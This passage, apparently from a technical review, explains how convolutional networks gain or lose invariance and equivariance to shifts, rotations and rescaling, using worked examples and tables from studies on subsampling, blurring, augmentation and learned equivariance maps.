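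In practice, convolutional networks often aren't invariant to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss tested VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, all trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 random validation images. In one test they cropped a square from each image and shifted the crop by one pixel. In another they shrank the image to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The predicted class changed for up to 30% of the images. One version of ResNet50 changed its prediction for 14% of images in the crop test and 29% in the black background test. Another version, trained in a different software package, did so for 6% and 20%.

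The black background mattered because it made the images unlike the training photographs, in which objects tend to be large and centred. Even with ordinary crops, the networks' predictions were nearly stable for images that closely resembled training images, but changed for almost 30% of images that did not. The proof covers every image, whereas augmentation had trained the networks to ignore shifts in images similar to the training images.

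Azulay and Weiss also trained a separate classifier on the activations of each of several layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the predictions based on early layers, and this percentage rose with depth. The result is contrary to the usual expectation that invariance grows with depth, although it also depends on the added classifiers.

Removing the subsampling from an AlexNet-style network left its accuracy on CIFAR-10 about the same, at roughly 80%, but made its predictions completely invariant to shifts, even for shrunken images on black backgrounds, which it had never seen in training. However, running every layer at full resolution takes a great deal of computation for large images.

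### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang proposed a remedy that requires less computation, which is to blur each channel just before subsampling it. In the example, the blur replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Subsampling then gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) for the original row and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) for the shifted one. The two outputs still differ, but both average 0.75, so global average pooling would now give the same result for both.

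The table shows the effect on trained networks. The blur covered seven positions for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, and the accuracies are for unshifted images.

| Network and training | Consistency without blur | With blur | Accuracy without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10, no shifted copies | 88.1% | 98.1% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, shifted copies | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
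| AlexNet, ImageNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |

On CIFAR-10, blurring alone improved consistency slightly more than augmentation alone. On ImageNet, the gains were modest. When Azulay and Weiss tested ImageNet networks with blurring on small images against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions.

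A nonlinearity such as the ReLU can undo the shift invariance that blurring before subsampling provides, because it can put back the kind of sharp detail that the blur removed. Suppose blurring and subsampling have produced (0, 4, 4, 0) for an image and (1, 6, 1, 0) for its shifted copy. Both add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies the ReLU, the results are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which add up to 0 and 1.

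Training also does not reliably find the best blur, because the loss does not reward consistency. When Zhang trained the weights of a five-position blur in a VGG network, starting from the fixed version, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy stayed about the same.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, avoid the problem by choosing which values to keep. A stride of 2 can keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values in a row, and their method keeps the set with more energy (a larger sum of squares). In Zhang's example the sets are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the method picks the second both before and after the shift. The method gives 100% consistency even before training. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, also reach 100%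 consistency, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and rotated MNIST, by centring the subsampling on a reference point that moves with the image.

The guarantee of Singh and colleagues covers whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the image, conditions that real movements rarely meet. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that a small transformer with energy-based selection had 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts but 87.5% for half-pixel shifts, compared with 82.0% for the unmodified network.

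When a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the picture and another enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. They tested a network built to be invariant to wrap-around shifts, and checked which other image of the same class had the most similar activations. For about one image in ten, some one-pixel movement of the crop changed which image was most similar. With an ordinary ResNet50, this happened for more than half of the images. The first network's predicted class was much steadier, changing in only about 1% of random one-pixel movements.

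### Dividing the error among layers

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how much each layer contributes to a network's total equivariance error. For each layer, they shift the input by a small distance t, run the layer, and shift the output back by t. If the layer is equivariant, the result is the same as without the shifts. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes with t, starting from t = 0. The final class scores have no positions to shift back, so for them the Lie derivative measures invariance.

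The errors of successive layers combine by the chain rule of calculus:

error of the network = Σᵢ Jᵢ × (error added by layer i),

where Jᵢ describes how strongly the later layers magnify or shrink a small change in layer i's output. Suppose the first of two layers adds an error of 0.1, and the second doubles its input and adds an error of 0.3. The total is 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, of which the first layer accounts for 0.2. In a real network the errors are lists of numbers that can partly cancel, so the sizes of the contributions need not add up to the size of the total.

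Gruver and colleagues examined convolutional networks on 100 ImageNet images and found that much of the error came from downsampling and the nonlinearities. Tests with whole-pixel shifts cannot detect the error from the nonlinearities, because the ReLU treats every position alike, but a half-pixel shift reveals it. For example, sampling a smooth wave at four positions gives (1, 0, −1, 0), and sampling it after a half-pixel shift gives (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71). Both sets of samples average zero, but after the ReLU their averages are 0.25 and about 0.35.

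In ResNet50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and rescaling as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause of the error for all three transformations.

They also measured 410 trained models. More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers, which have no built-in tendency toward equivariance. Zhang's blur reduced ResNet50's error, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it at least as much, and often more. The measure covers only very small transformations, so a low error doesn't guarantee a stable answer when an object moves across the image. As in Azulay and Weiss's tests, the learned stability was weaker on unfamiliar data, in this case medical images.

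### How training changes the effect of pooling

Pooling was supposed to help with small distortions as well as exact shifts. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) quote a 1990 paper in which LeCun and colleagues credit it with "a certain level of invariance to distortions and translations". To test this, Ruderman and colleagues warped ImageNet images by moving a grid of 25 control points up to 10 pixels each way and smoothing the result. They measured the cosine distance between a layer's activations for the original and warped images, divided by the median distance between different images.

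One study compared VGG-style networks that used max pooling with others that used stride-2 convolutions instead. Before training, the networks with pooling were less sensitive to image warping. Training made them more sensitive, and afterward the two kinds had nearly the same sensitivity at every layer. On CIFAR-10, networks that used five different ways of shrinking the feature maps also had nearly the same sensitivity after training.

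Ruderman and colleagues propose filter smoothness as the explanation. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar works much like a coarser filter combined with averaging, so a network can learn the effect of pooling. Smoothing the random starting weights made untrained networks more stable, and training on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 made the filters smoother. When the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the designs no longer converged to similar stability, so this convergence depends on having a real task to learn.

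These results do not conflict with the finding that subsampling breaks invariance. Every network in the comparison halved its grids at the same points, so the experiment compared ways of subsampling but did not test the effect of removing it.

### Fully connected layers and global averaging

Even perfectly equivariant convolutional layers don't make the output invariant if the classifier is sensitive to position. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each activation at each position, so when an object moves, its activations are multiplied by different weights.

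This helps explain the results of *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018), whose networks all had a fully connected layer of 100 units. Kauderer-Abrams placed MNIST digits in a 40-by-40 frame and trained five designs with different numbers and orders of convolutional and pooling layers. One copy of each design was trained on 50,000 centred digits and another on four shifted versions each of 12,500 digits, so the training sets were the same size. Kauderer-Abrams then measured the distance between the class scores for a centred digit and for the same digit shifted by up to 10 pixels each way, and divided it by the median distance between scores for different classes.

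Every network trained on shifted digits was more invariant than every network trained on centred ones. For example, a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was more invariant than networks with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained only on centred digits. Among the networks trained on shifted digits, the deeper ones were more invariant, but the choice between convolution and pooling made no clear difference. Augmentation therefore mattered more than design in this comparison, but the networks tested did not include the design for which the proof holds, which has global pooling and no subsampling.

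In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) changed the last stage of VGG-16. They kept the pretrained convolutional layers fixed and trained four classifiers on 60,000 ImageNet images from 160 classes. They then shifted test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction, filling the gaps with repeated copies of the image to avoid black edges.

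| Variant | What the classifier reads | Trained weights | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean drop from centred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Every activation of the last convolutional stage | 5,243,040 | 64.0% | 9 points |
| Final | The averages of that stage's 512 channels | 82,080 | 66.4% | 6 points |
| Multi | Channel averages from all five stages | 235,680 | 63.6% | 5 points |
| Flat | Multi's averages and every activation of the last stage | 5,478,560 | 67% | 9 points |

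Final needs 512 weights for each of the 160 classes plus 160 constants, or 82,080 numbers, while Base needs separate weights for every position. Final was more accurate than Base with under 2% of the trained weights. Flat has all of Multi's averages, but its accuracy dropped as much as Base's, so adding position-free information did not help while the classifier still had position information. The abstract presents an accuracy of 66.4% alongside a reduction in the drop from 9 points to 5, but the accuracy is Final's and the reduction is Multi's.

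Neither variant is fully invariant, because the convolutional layers still subsample. In a small MNIST network with global average pooling, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell as the shift grew, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width, as expected from Zhang's example. They conclude that changing the architecture is a better strategy than augmentation alone, but comparing four classifiers on the same convolutional layers does not test that.

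The changes gave no advantage for rotation or rescaling. All four variants lost accuracy steadily as Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated the images by up to 20°. At 20°, Base and Flat were still above 62% accuracy, and Multi was the least accurate. Base and Flat also did slightly better on shrunken images.

A global average stays the same when activations only move within a channel. Rotation and rescaling also change the number and size of the activations, and averaging over positions preserves those differences. Suppose a filter responds to a left-to-right step from dark to bright, and the image contains a vertical line three pixels long with brightness 5. The filter gives 5 in each of three rows, for a total of 15. After a quarter turn the line is horizontal and only its left end produces a step, so the total is 5. If the image is instead enlarged to twice its size, the vertical line is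 six pixels long and the total is 30.

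## How invariance is distributed over the layers, and what augmentation adds

A convolutional network's architecture gives it some invariance to shifts but little to rotation or scaling, so the rest has to come from training. To find where invariance arises, researchers score each layer's invariance and plot the scores against depth, producing the network's invariance profile. Comparing the profiles of two networks with the same architecture, only one of which was trained on augmented images, shows which layers augmentation changed.

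### Four designs, with and without rotated images

Quiroga and colleagues published such profiles for rotation in 2019. They measured invariance by normalized variance, so lower scores mean more invariance. They compared a simple convolutional network, a 16-layer VGG network, a ResNet, and the AllConvolutional network, which has no fully connected layers. For each design and dataset, they trained one network on upright images and another on images rotated by random angles between 0° and 360°. They trained the networks on rotated images for about twice as many epochs (passes through the training images). On MNIST, all networks were about 99% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on upright images reached 65% to 75% accuracy, and those trained on rotated images did about 6% worse.

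Training on rotated images lowered the average score in all eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, the AllConvolutional network's average fell from 0.73 to 0.44 and the VGG network's from 0.66 to 0.50. The profiles show which layers caused the drop.

| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Scores rise with depth | Scores rise with depth |
| Rotated | Much the same, except for lower scores in the last layers | Low scores in early layers, high in middle layers, low in final layers |

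Quiroga and colleagues attribute the rise in the networks trained on upright images to accumulated errors. These networks were never trained on rotated images, so their response to one is essentially arbitrary, and each layer adds to the deviations it receives. On MNIST, the drop in the last layers was less clear in the larger designs, although the ResNet's scores fell noticeably after layer 35.

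The drop in the final layers fits the usual expectation that invariance appears near the output, but the low scores in early layers seem not to. In their abstract, Quiroga and colleagues emphasise that the lower layers are the most invariant, contrary to the advice to put equivariance near the input and invariance near the output. That fairly summarises the networks trained on upright images, but omits the invariant final layers of the CIFAR-10 networks trained on rotated ones. Low scores also do not rule out equivariance in early layers, because normalized variance measures only the size of a change. These layers may still change predictably, and so may the high-scoring middle layers.

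The paper's conclusion has the trend backwards. Quiroga and colleagues write there that invariance increases with depth except in the final layers, where augmented networks have "a sharp increase in invariance". They probably meant that variance increases with depth, because their results describe a rise in variance, and a sharp increase in invariance would not be an exception if invariance were already increasing.

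They also contradict themselves about the class-by-class scores, which compare each image only with others of its class. They first write that these scores are significantly higher than the ordinary ones, and later that they are lower in every layer. In their tables, the class-by-class average is higher for all 16 networks, so "lower" is almost certainly a slip.

### Thirty trainings of one design

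The 2019 profiles come from one network per design and training set, so chance differences between networks could have affected them. But in 2023, Quiroga and colleagues found almost the same profile in all 30 copies of a simple network with convolutional, max pooling and fully connected layers. They repeated the experiment for each dataset and for rotations, changes of size and shifts, with 25 versions of each image. The changes of size included stretching in one direction, and the shifts went up to 15% of the image.

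Quiroga and colleagues also used the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the 30 networks had the same distribution of scores within each layer. Only a few p-values exceeded 0.1%. They treat a high p-value as the sign of a difference and conclude that the distributions match. But a low p-value is normally the evidence of a difference, so the test as they describe it suggests that the distributions differ. Because a layer can contain many activations, the test may have detected differences too small to matter. The closeness of the 30 curves is better evidence that the profile is reproducible.

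They also scored the networks at intervals during training. The profile took roughly its final shape within the first one or two epochs. The scores of the early convolutional layers changed little, while those of the last convolutional layers and the fully connected layers changed more and mostly fell. Stronger augmentation also affected mainly the fully connected layers.

Quiroga and colleagues make two conflicting statements about how training changes the profile. They first write that the settled profile differs from that of the untrained network, but shortly afterwards they write that the distribution of invariance before and after training is "quite similar". Their evidence for the similarity is that the results are stable across random starting weights, which does not show that training leaves the profile unchanged. Suppose every untrained copy of a three-layer network has scores close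 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and every trained copy has scores close to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The profile is then reproducible both before and after training, although training has changed it a great deal. Their measurements during training suggest a similar pattern, in which the scores before and after training are similar in the early layers but differ near the output.

Related publications differ on what determines how invariance is distributed over the layers. In a 2020 overview of a doctoral thesis, *Invariance and Same-Equivariance Measures for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga concludes that the structure of a network's invariance depends on the dataset and the transformations, but not on the exact weights, whether random or trained. Among design choices, filter size had an effect, while batch normalization, which standardises activations during training, did not. In the abstract of a 2021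 article with the same title, Quiroga makes the stronger claim that the distribution depends "only on the network design and not on the training process". The results from 2019 and 2023 contradict this, because networks of the same design had different profiles after training with and without augmentation.

Starting from pretrained weights can also affect invariance. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge and colleagues trained four architectures, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, on overhead images of maritime objects. Five networks of each architecture started from random weights and five from weights pretrained on ImageNet, where most objects appear upright. The networks that started from random weights were more invariant to rotation, measured by Euclidean distance just before the classifier. There was no such clear difference in the class probabilities.

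### How augmentation can work through the classifier

One reason augmentation might mainly affect the last layers is that a classifier can learn to ignore activations that a transformation changes. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, derive this effect for a classifier that computes a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the activations of a frozen layer. Let s be the score for one transformed copy of an image, s̄ the mean score over all its copies, and ℓ the loss for a given score. The loss that training with augmentation minimises is then approximately

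average loss ≈ ℓ(s̄) + ½ ℓ″(s̄) × variance of s over the copies,

where ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss. The last term is a penalty on the variance of the score. It does not require the features themselves to be stable.

Suppose two copies of an image have the features (2, 1) and (2, −1), and higher scores are better. Weights of (1, 1) give scores of 3 and 1, while weights of (1, 0) give 2 and 2, so the mean score is 2 in both cases. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the average loss is 0.181 for the first pair of scores and 0.127 for the second. The approximation, with a curvature of 0.105 and a variance of 1, gives 0.179 for the first pair. Training on both copies therefore favours a classifier that ignores the second feature, even though that feature varies as much as before.

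The derivation does not hold exactly for deep networks, because their features change during training. Still, Dao and colleagues found signs of the same effect in LeNet, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, training LeNet on the averaged features without the variance penalty gave about the same result as training it without augmentation. They suggest that the penalty may be the main effect of augmentation in networks that learn their own features.

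Another experiment by Dao and colleagues indicates that the layers before the classifier matter too. They ran rotated copies of each image separately through the first few layers of LeNet, averaged the activations, and ran only the average through the remaining layers. Averaging late in the network could save 30% of the computation and keep 92% of the accuracy gain from augmentation, while averaging at the first layer could remove almost all of the gain. So the benefit of augmentation depended on some of the earlier layers processing the copies separately.

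### A ResNet that changed early

In the same paper, Dao and colleagues measured what augmentation does to each layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The network has an initial convolution, three blocks of nine residual units (groups of layers with a shortcut connection) and global average pooling. For each layer, they computed the mean squared difference D between the activations for an image and for its transformed copies. They then compared networks trained with and without the augmentation in question:

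R = D with augmentation / D without augmentation.

An R below 1 means that augmentation has made the layer's activations more stable. Averaged over ten trials, R was below 1 in every layer except the first one or two. It fell fastest in the first block and again at the final pooling.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 profiles, in which augmentation hardly affected the early layers. But the first block extends to layers that can respond to complete objects, if each unit contains two 3-by-3 convolutions, as is common in ResNets for CIFAR-10. The block then ends 19 layers into the network, where an activation depends on a patch of 39 by 39 pixels, larger than the whole 32-by-32 image.

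Because R compares two networks, a steep fall in the first block also does not show that this block is the most invariant part of either network. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it. If R falls from 1 to 0.6 in the first block and stays at 0.6 for the next two, the later blocks are just as affected by augmentation, but they have mostly preserved a difference that arose earlier.

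Another difficulty is that Dao and colleagues did not divide D by the differences between images. If augmentation halved every activation in a layer, R would be 0.25, but the copies of an image would be no more alike relative to other images, and normalized variance would not change. Their result is therefore good evidence that activations differ less between copies of an image after augmentation, but weaker evidence that the layers have become more invariant as Quiroga and colleagues measure it.

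Both networks have the same final pooling layer, and pooling makes activations more stable with or without augmentation. The fall in R at this layer therefore means that pooling stabilizes the augmented network's activations more. Suppose a transformation changes a two-position channel from (4, 0) to (0, 6) in the network without augmentation, and from (4, 0) to (0, 4) in the one with it. The mean squared differences are 26 and 16, so R is 0.62. After averaging, the channel goes from 2 to 3 in the first network but stays at 2 in the second, so R is 0. One possible explanation for the fall is that augmentation trains the convolutional layers to move activations around within a channel without changing their total.

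### Less invariant than expected

Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, found no increase in invariance with depth, even in a network trained with augmentation. They used All-CNN, the nine-layer design that Quiroga and colleagues call AllConvolutional, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with random geometric transformations and changes of brightness and contrast. Their invariance score for an image at a given layer is

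σ = 1 − (difference from its transformed copy) / (average difference from other images),

where the differences are mean squared differences between activations. A score of 1 means the copy produces identical activations, and 0 means it differs as much as another image does. Hernández-García and colleagues scored all 10,000 test images under five random transformations each, using at most half the strength of the training transformations.

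They also scored the raw pixels, and no layer was more invariant than the pixels. The pixels are a demanding baseline because photographs differ greatly in overall brightness. If a pixel takes the values 190, 200 and 210 as a bright photograph rotates, and 40, 50 and 60 as a dark one does, its normalized variance is 100/11,250, or about 0.01, before any processing. A filter that responds only to edges discards the overall brightness, which is the main difference between the two photographs, so its score can easily be worse. The low scores of early layers in the 2019 profiles for CIFAR-10 may likewise come partly from the photographs rather than from anything the layers learned.

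Hernández-García and colleagues then trained a second network with an additional loss that rewards invariance in each layer. During training, a network processes images in small groups called batches. They put several transformed copies of each image into every batch and computed, for each layer,

invariance loss = average difference between copies of the same image / average difference between all images in the batch.

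To reduce this loss, the network has to bring copies of the same image closer together relative to other images. Shrinking all its activations would not help, because both averages would shrink equally. The combined invariance losses had a weight of 0.1 and the classification loss 0.9. The last layer's invariance loss had ten times the weight of the first layer's, to imitate the primate visual system, where responses in later areas change less when an object's size, position or lighting changes.

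With the additional loss, invariance increased with depth in every layer but the last. Hernández-García and colleagues suggest that this is because the classification loss dominates the last layer. During training, the invariance loss kept increasing in the ordinary network, so the copies of an image moved further apart relative to other images as the network learned to classify them. In the network with the additional loss, it rose during the first epochs and then fell in all layers except the last.

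The additional loss increased training time by about 10% and hardly affected accuracy, which was 92.2% compared with 91.5% for the ordinary network. Hernández-García and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these figures, so the 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that the invariance helped. But a network can clearly classify transformed images about equally well with much less invariance in its inner layers.

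### Why the studies name different layers

| Study | Network | Transformations | What they compared | Where invariance appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiroga and colleagues, 2019 | Four designs | Full rotation | Scores of layers, with and without augmentation | Early and final layers on CIFAR-10 |
| Quiroga and colleagues, 2023 | Simple network | Rotation, size, shift | Scores of layers at increasing strengths of augmentation | Mostly fully connected layers |
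| Dao and colleagues | ResNet | The augmentation used in training | Ratio of changes with and without augmentation | First block and final pooling |
| Hernández-García and colleagues | All-CNN | Geometry, brightness, contrast | Layers and raw pixels, all with augmentation | No layer beyond the pixels |

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. The invented scores below are normalized variances for three layers of one network design.

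| Layer | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Reduction | Percentage reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |

The early layer is the most invariant in both networks. Augmentation reduces the late layer's score the most in absolute terms but the early layer's the most in percentage terms, so whether it appears to affect mainly late or early layers depends on which measure a researcher reports. If the raw pixels had a score of 0.1, no layer would be more invariant than the pixels. Hernández-García and colleagues did not test a network trained without augmentation, so their result doesn't show whether augmentation had made the layers more invariant.

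The scores also depend on how each study combines the channels of a layer. Suppose a layer has two channels, both with a transformation variance of 1, but with sample variances of 100 and 1. Quiroga and colleagues would average the ratios 0.01 and 1, which gives a middling score of about 0.5. Hernández-García and colleagues add up the differences over the whole layer before dividing, so the ratio is 2/101 and their invariance score is about 0.98, which is close to perfect. Channels that differ strongly between images dominate their score, while Quiroga and colleagues weight every channel equally.

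Architecture probably explains some of the contrast between the simple network of 2023 and the ResNet. The simple network has several fully connected layers, which can learn to combine activations from different positions and channels into features that change little when the image is transformed. A ResNet has only one fully connected layer after the pooling, and it computes the class scores. Averaging over positions does not by itself remove the effects of rotation or rescaling, so a ResNet's convolutional layers have to produce more of the invariance.

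The evidence is most consistent for the late layers, where it includes the studies by Quiroga and colleagues and the fall in R at the ResNet's final pooling. Kvinge and colleagues also found that ordinary networks trained on rotated MNIST digits became more invariant during training just before the classifier and in their class probabilities. They saw no comparable increase in the equivariance of the preceding layers and inferred that the final layers produce the invariance. That inference is indirect, because their test of the inner layers checked whether each channel rotates with the image, not whether its activations stay the same. In 2026, Lin and colleagues found that augmentation increased invariance throughout a network. The score in the deepest layer was about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it.

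The studies also used different transformations, and a full rotation alters an image far more than the changes Hernández-García and colleagues used. A layer's sensitivity also depends on what information it contains. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, adding a summary of an image's colours to a layer's activations mainly affected their sensitivity to colour changes, while adding a summary of its edges affected sensitivity to geometric changes.

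He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, found that the kind of augmentation also affects how a network represents untransformed images. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with eight kinds of augmentation and recorded activations for 10,000 unmodified test images. They treated each image as a point whose coordinates are its activations, and aligned the clouds of points before comparing networks, so that differences in overall scale or orientation did not count. Each kind of augmentation shifted the points in a different direction. The angles between these directions ranged from about 60° to 81°, where 90° would mean that two augmentations shifted the points in unrelated directions.

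They also compared the effects of augmentation and of different random starting weights. The augmentation added random noise to a square patch of each training image. Weak noise changed the arrangement of the points about as much as new starting weights did, and only stronger noise had a clearly larger effect. Two networks can therefore represent the same images differently even if they have almost the same invariance profile, as the 30 copies in the 2023 experiment did. Because the test images were all untransformed, these comparisons do not measure invariance.

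## Equivariance: layers that keep transformation information in a changed form

A poor invariance score means that a layer's activations change when the image is transformed, but the layer may not have lost any information. If one fixed rule turns any image's activations into those of its rotated copy, later layers can still correct for the rotation or ignore it. Researchers usually look for a linear rule, in which each new activation is a weighted sum of the old ones.

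### Four edge detectors

For example, four channels could detect edges at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° in a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. Both rows of the 0° filter are (−1, 1), so it responds when the right side is brighter than the left. Rotating it anticlockwise by 90°, 180° and 270° produces the other three filters, which respond to a brighter top, left side and bottom respectively.

For a patch with the rows 1 5 and 0 4, the 0° filter gives −1 + 5 − 0 + 4 = 8 and the 90° filter gives 1 + 5 − 0 − 4 = 2. The other two give −8 and −2, which the ReLU turns into zeros, so the activations are (8, 2, 0, 0). Turning the patch anticlockwise by 90° gives the rows 5 4 and 1 0, and the activations become (0, 8, 2, 0). Each value has moved to the next channel, and the last has moved to the first. Multiplying the old activations by the matrix

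| | Old 0° | Old 90° | Old 180° | Old 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New 180° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New 270° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

gives the new ones, whatever the patch. The maximum of the four channels is 8 both before and after the turn, so a layer that takes this maximum is invariant to quarter turns.

Suppose a second patch has twice the contrast and gives (16, 4, 0, 0). Over the four possible quarter turns of both patches, the normalized variance of each channel is about 4.2, much worse than the 1 that unrelated random numbers would give. The normalized variance of the maximum across channels is 0. A layer can therefore have a very poor invariance score even when a simple operation, such as taking this maximum, would make its output perfectly invariant.

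Some layers allow no such rule. Suppose the layer had only the 0° and 90° channels. A patch with the rows 0 4 and 0 4 and one with the rows 0 2 and 0 6 would both give (8, 0). After a quarter turn, the first would give (0, 8) and the second (4, 8), and no rule can turn (8, 0) into both. The results differ because the rotation turns the second patch's bottom edge, which the layer ignores, into a right edge, which it detects. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, states that a rule exists exactly when any two inputs with the same activations still have the same activations as each other after the transformation. A layer can therefore lose information and still follow a rule. For example, the maximum of the four channels loses the edge's orientation, but it stays the same after a quarter turn.

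### Learning the map

The filters of a trained network are rarely exact copies of each other, so Lenc and Vedaldi estimated the maps from data for each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, using the activations before the ReLU. The fifth layer has 43,264 activations, so a linear map with a separate weight for every pair would need about 1.9 billion weights. They reduced this number by moving each activation to the position where the transformation would take it, then applying small filters that recombine the channels. With 3-by-3 filters and 256 channels, this takes about 590,000 weights.

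They trained the maps in two ways. One was to match the mapped activations as closely as possible to the actual activations for the transformed image. The other was to insert the map between two layers of the network, where it compensated for a transformation of the input image, and to adjust only the map so that the network classified as many images correctly as possible.

The table shows the ImageNet error rates with maps of the second kind. The unmodified network has an error rate of 43% on ordinary images.

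| Map inserted after | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

After the first layer, a linear map undoes a quarter turn almost completely. The map works less well after deeper layers, but even after the fifth it removes about two thirds of the error that the turn adds. AlexNet's training did not deliberately include upside-down or sideways photographs, so these layers preserved much of what the classifier needed without being trained to do so.

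Horizontal flips need no correction from the map, because AlexNet was trained on mirror images. The maps do help with shrunken images, reducing the error from 61% to between 45% and 50%, although Lenc and Vedaldi write that shrinking needs no correction either.

These error rates are not a strict test of equivariance, because a map trained on class labels only has to preserve what the later layers use. From the third layer on, maps trained this way gave much better classification than maps trained to match the activations, but matched the activations less well. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that a close match does not always mean good classification. Sun found a more extreme case, in which a random rotation of the activations scored better on one geometric measure than a correctly fitted map but ruined the network's answers.

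### Which channels map to themselves

A learned map also shows which channels are invariant. If a channel's new activations depend mainly on its own old ones, its row of weights is concentrated on that channel. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced such rows with a rescaled copy of the channel, starting with the most concentrated. They counted how many rows they could replace before classification became more than 5% worse than with the full map.

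| Layer | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 55% | 99% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | 89% | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 18% | 98% | 22% |

Nearly all channels are invariant to horizontal flips and shrinking by the fourth or fifth layer. For vertical flips and rotations, the share of invariant channels peaks in the first layer and never exceeds about a third after that. The usual expectation that invariance grows with depth therefore holds for the kinds of changes present in AlexNet's training data, but not for unfamiliar ones.

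"Invariant" has a weaker meaning here than usual. A channel counts as invariant even if its pattern turns with the image, as long as the pattern stays in the same channel, because the map moves activations to their new positions before it recombines the channels. Such a channel becomes strictly invariant only after averaging over positions.

### Maps between different networks

Lenc and Vedaldi used the same approach to connect the first layers of one network to the later layers of another, through a linear map they called a stitching layer. Without this map, joining another network's first layers to AlexNet's later ones gave an error rate above 99%, because the two networks' channels are in a different order and respond to different things. With a learned map and both networks trained on ImageNet, the error rate was 43% when the join came after the first layer and 50% when it came after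 the fifth. If the first part had trained on photographs of places instead, the error rose from 43% to 65%.

Fifth-layer activations were thus about as hard to convert into a form AlexNet could use when they came from a rotated image as when they came from a different ImageNet network. In both cases, early-layer activations converted almost perfectly. Lenc and Vedaldi infer that early layers hold a generic description of the image and that later layers are more specific to the task.

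Lenc and Vedaldi also tested the maps on a new task, estimating the angle of cats' heads by comparing many candidate rotations. They had learned the maps from images without cats. For each candidate, they either rotated the image and recomputed its activations, or applied a learned map to activations they had computed once. On randomly rotated pictures, using the maps raised the average error from 13.2° to 15.0° in the third layer and from 12.9° to 17.4° in the fifth. The maps were again less accurate in the deeper layer, but both errors were far below the 86.9° that came from always guessing the same angle.

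### Rotated copies of features in InceptionV1

A learned map can work without anyone knowing what its weights mean. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for the mechanism behind equivariance by inspecting individual channels of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They found that many channels detect the same feature in different orientations, much like the four edge detectors.

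For example, ten channels detect curves, each at a different orientation. Rotating the image mostly changes which of these channels respond, so it amounts to reordering them. Olah and colleagues checked this by rotating images that strongly activated one curve detector, and found that the other detectors responded at the expected angles.

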